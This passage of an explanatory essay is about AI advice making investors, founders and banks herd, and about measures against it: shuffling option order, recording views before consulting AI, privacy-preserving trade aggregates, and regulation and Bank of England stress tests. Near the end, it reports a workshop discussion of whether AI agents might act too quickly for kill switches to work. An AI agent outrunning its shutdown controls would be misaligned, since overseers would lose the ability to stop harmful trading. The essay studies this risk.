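The order of the list still matters. Suppose 60% of clients take whichever of three similar options comes first, and the rest divide evenly among the three. If everyone sees the same order, about 73% choose the first option. If the advisor shuffles the order for each client, each option gets about a third, and nobody receives less information. Shuffling doesn't correct odds that are wrong for everyone, though, or add ideas that the model never suggests. Telling founders how many others have received the same suggestion would give them another reason to choose differently.

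### Deciding before asking

People can protect their independence by writing down their own view before they consult an advisor. The order matters because removing an AI suggestion later doesn't necessarily remove the ideas it has already given them (Heydari, 2026, *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*).

Heydari sets out when a delay is worth its cost. Let g be the immediate benefit of giving everyone the same advice, Δρ the resulting increase in how much their searches overlap, and ν the future value lost for each unit of overlap. Leaving aside smaller effects, it is better to keep people's information different when

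ν Δρ > g

If shared advice brings a team an immediate gain of 2 and raises overlap by 0.2, the team should delay it only if ν, the loss from a full unit of overlap, is greater than 10. Nobody seems to have measured ν for founders or investors. It is likely to be high when many options remain untried, and to fall as people settle the main questions. Heydari therefore suggests working independently first and sharing information later, but not on a fixed schedule, since new evidence can make independence valuable again.

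This framework does not test the remedy. In related experiments that Heydari cites, interfaces that required more deliberate thought made people rely less on wrong AI advice but took more effort to use. Forming a view before consulting the AI also does not guarantee independence. The executives who predicted Nvidia's share price had made their own forecasts before they consulted ChatGPT, and it still made them more optimistic.

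Writing views down is most useful if somebody collects them. In the earlier example of 100 people who consult an advisor as accurate as they are, the advice made each person more accurate but made the group's average much less accurate. The group can avoid that loss by averaging the views people recorded before asking, and each person can still use the advice for their own decision. An investment committee can do this in a few minutes, but a stock market can't, because prices reflect only the trades people make after taking advice.

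### What regulators measure and require

Researchers can audit models for similarity by giving them all the same questions, as several of the studies of shared errors did. Checking whether clients also trade alike requires data that no single firm holds. Kohli shows how firms could pool it without revealing anyone's trades. Each platform converts every client's net trade to a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds up the results. If S is one day's total for all N clients, then

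effective number = N² / (average of S²)

With 1,000 independent clients, S is typically about 32 above or below zero, and the formula gives roughly 1,000. If S is typically 500 above or below zero, the formula gives 4. A supervisor would see only the total, with enough random noise added to hide each client. In Kohli's tests with ten million clients, a trading limit based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days.

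Total trades also predicted extreme selling better than similarity between models did. Kohli combined total trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices into a single index, and tested it on 80 simulated economies not used to fit the forecast. The index explained 56% of the variation in later extreme selling, compared with 12% for the correlation of clients' views. All the economies came from the same model as the index, so it may do worse in real markets. Founders and governments leave no comparable record of trades, so an audit of the models' answers is probably the best available measure for them.

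Existing rules on shared dependence mostly concern suppliers that stop working. Reed and colleagues describe two such rules. The EU regulation DORA treats technology suppliers to financial firms as critical infrastructure, and Britain can designate suppliers as "critical third parties" and impose similar duties on them. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected Britain to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. That April, parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the finance ministry for not committing to that date, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

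Such rules can make an outage less damaging, but they don't address a model that works reliably and gives every bank the same mistaken advice. The EU's AI Act requires each developer of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate its own models for systemic risks, but complying doesn't require anyone to compare the advice of different models. Competition law offers little help, because companies that follow the same advice haven't agreed to anything.

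Stress tests could reveal shared reactions. Reed and colleagues report that the Treasury Committee asked for AI-specific tests by the end of 2026. In October the Bank of England was still considering such tests, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November the Bank announced that its 2027 test of operational resilience would include advanced AI. That test covers cyberattacks and disrupted services, not herding, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

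The Bank of England is studying herding separately. Business Quarter describes Project Logos, in which the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, let AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also mention a workshop on how shared technology could spread stress between firms, where members discussed whether AI agents might act too quickly for kill switches to work.

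This work focuses on software that acts on its own, although advice is much more common. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of respondents to the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. A stress test of advice could give many firms the same crisis scenario, let them consult their usual models, and add up what they would buy and sell. This would take staff time, but no client would have to accept worse advice.

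Grants can protect unusual ventures, which none of these financial rules does. A public funder can spread its risks more easily than an advisor can, because it serves the whole public and doesn't owe any applicant the best possible odds. New Zealand's Health Research Council, for example, has used lotteries to choose among eligible proposals for some of its research grants. A lottery will sometimes pick a weaker proposal over a stronger one, but this matters little when reviewers can't reliably tell them apart. If reviewers start to consult the same AI model, a lottery also gives proposals that the model underrates a chance of funding.
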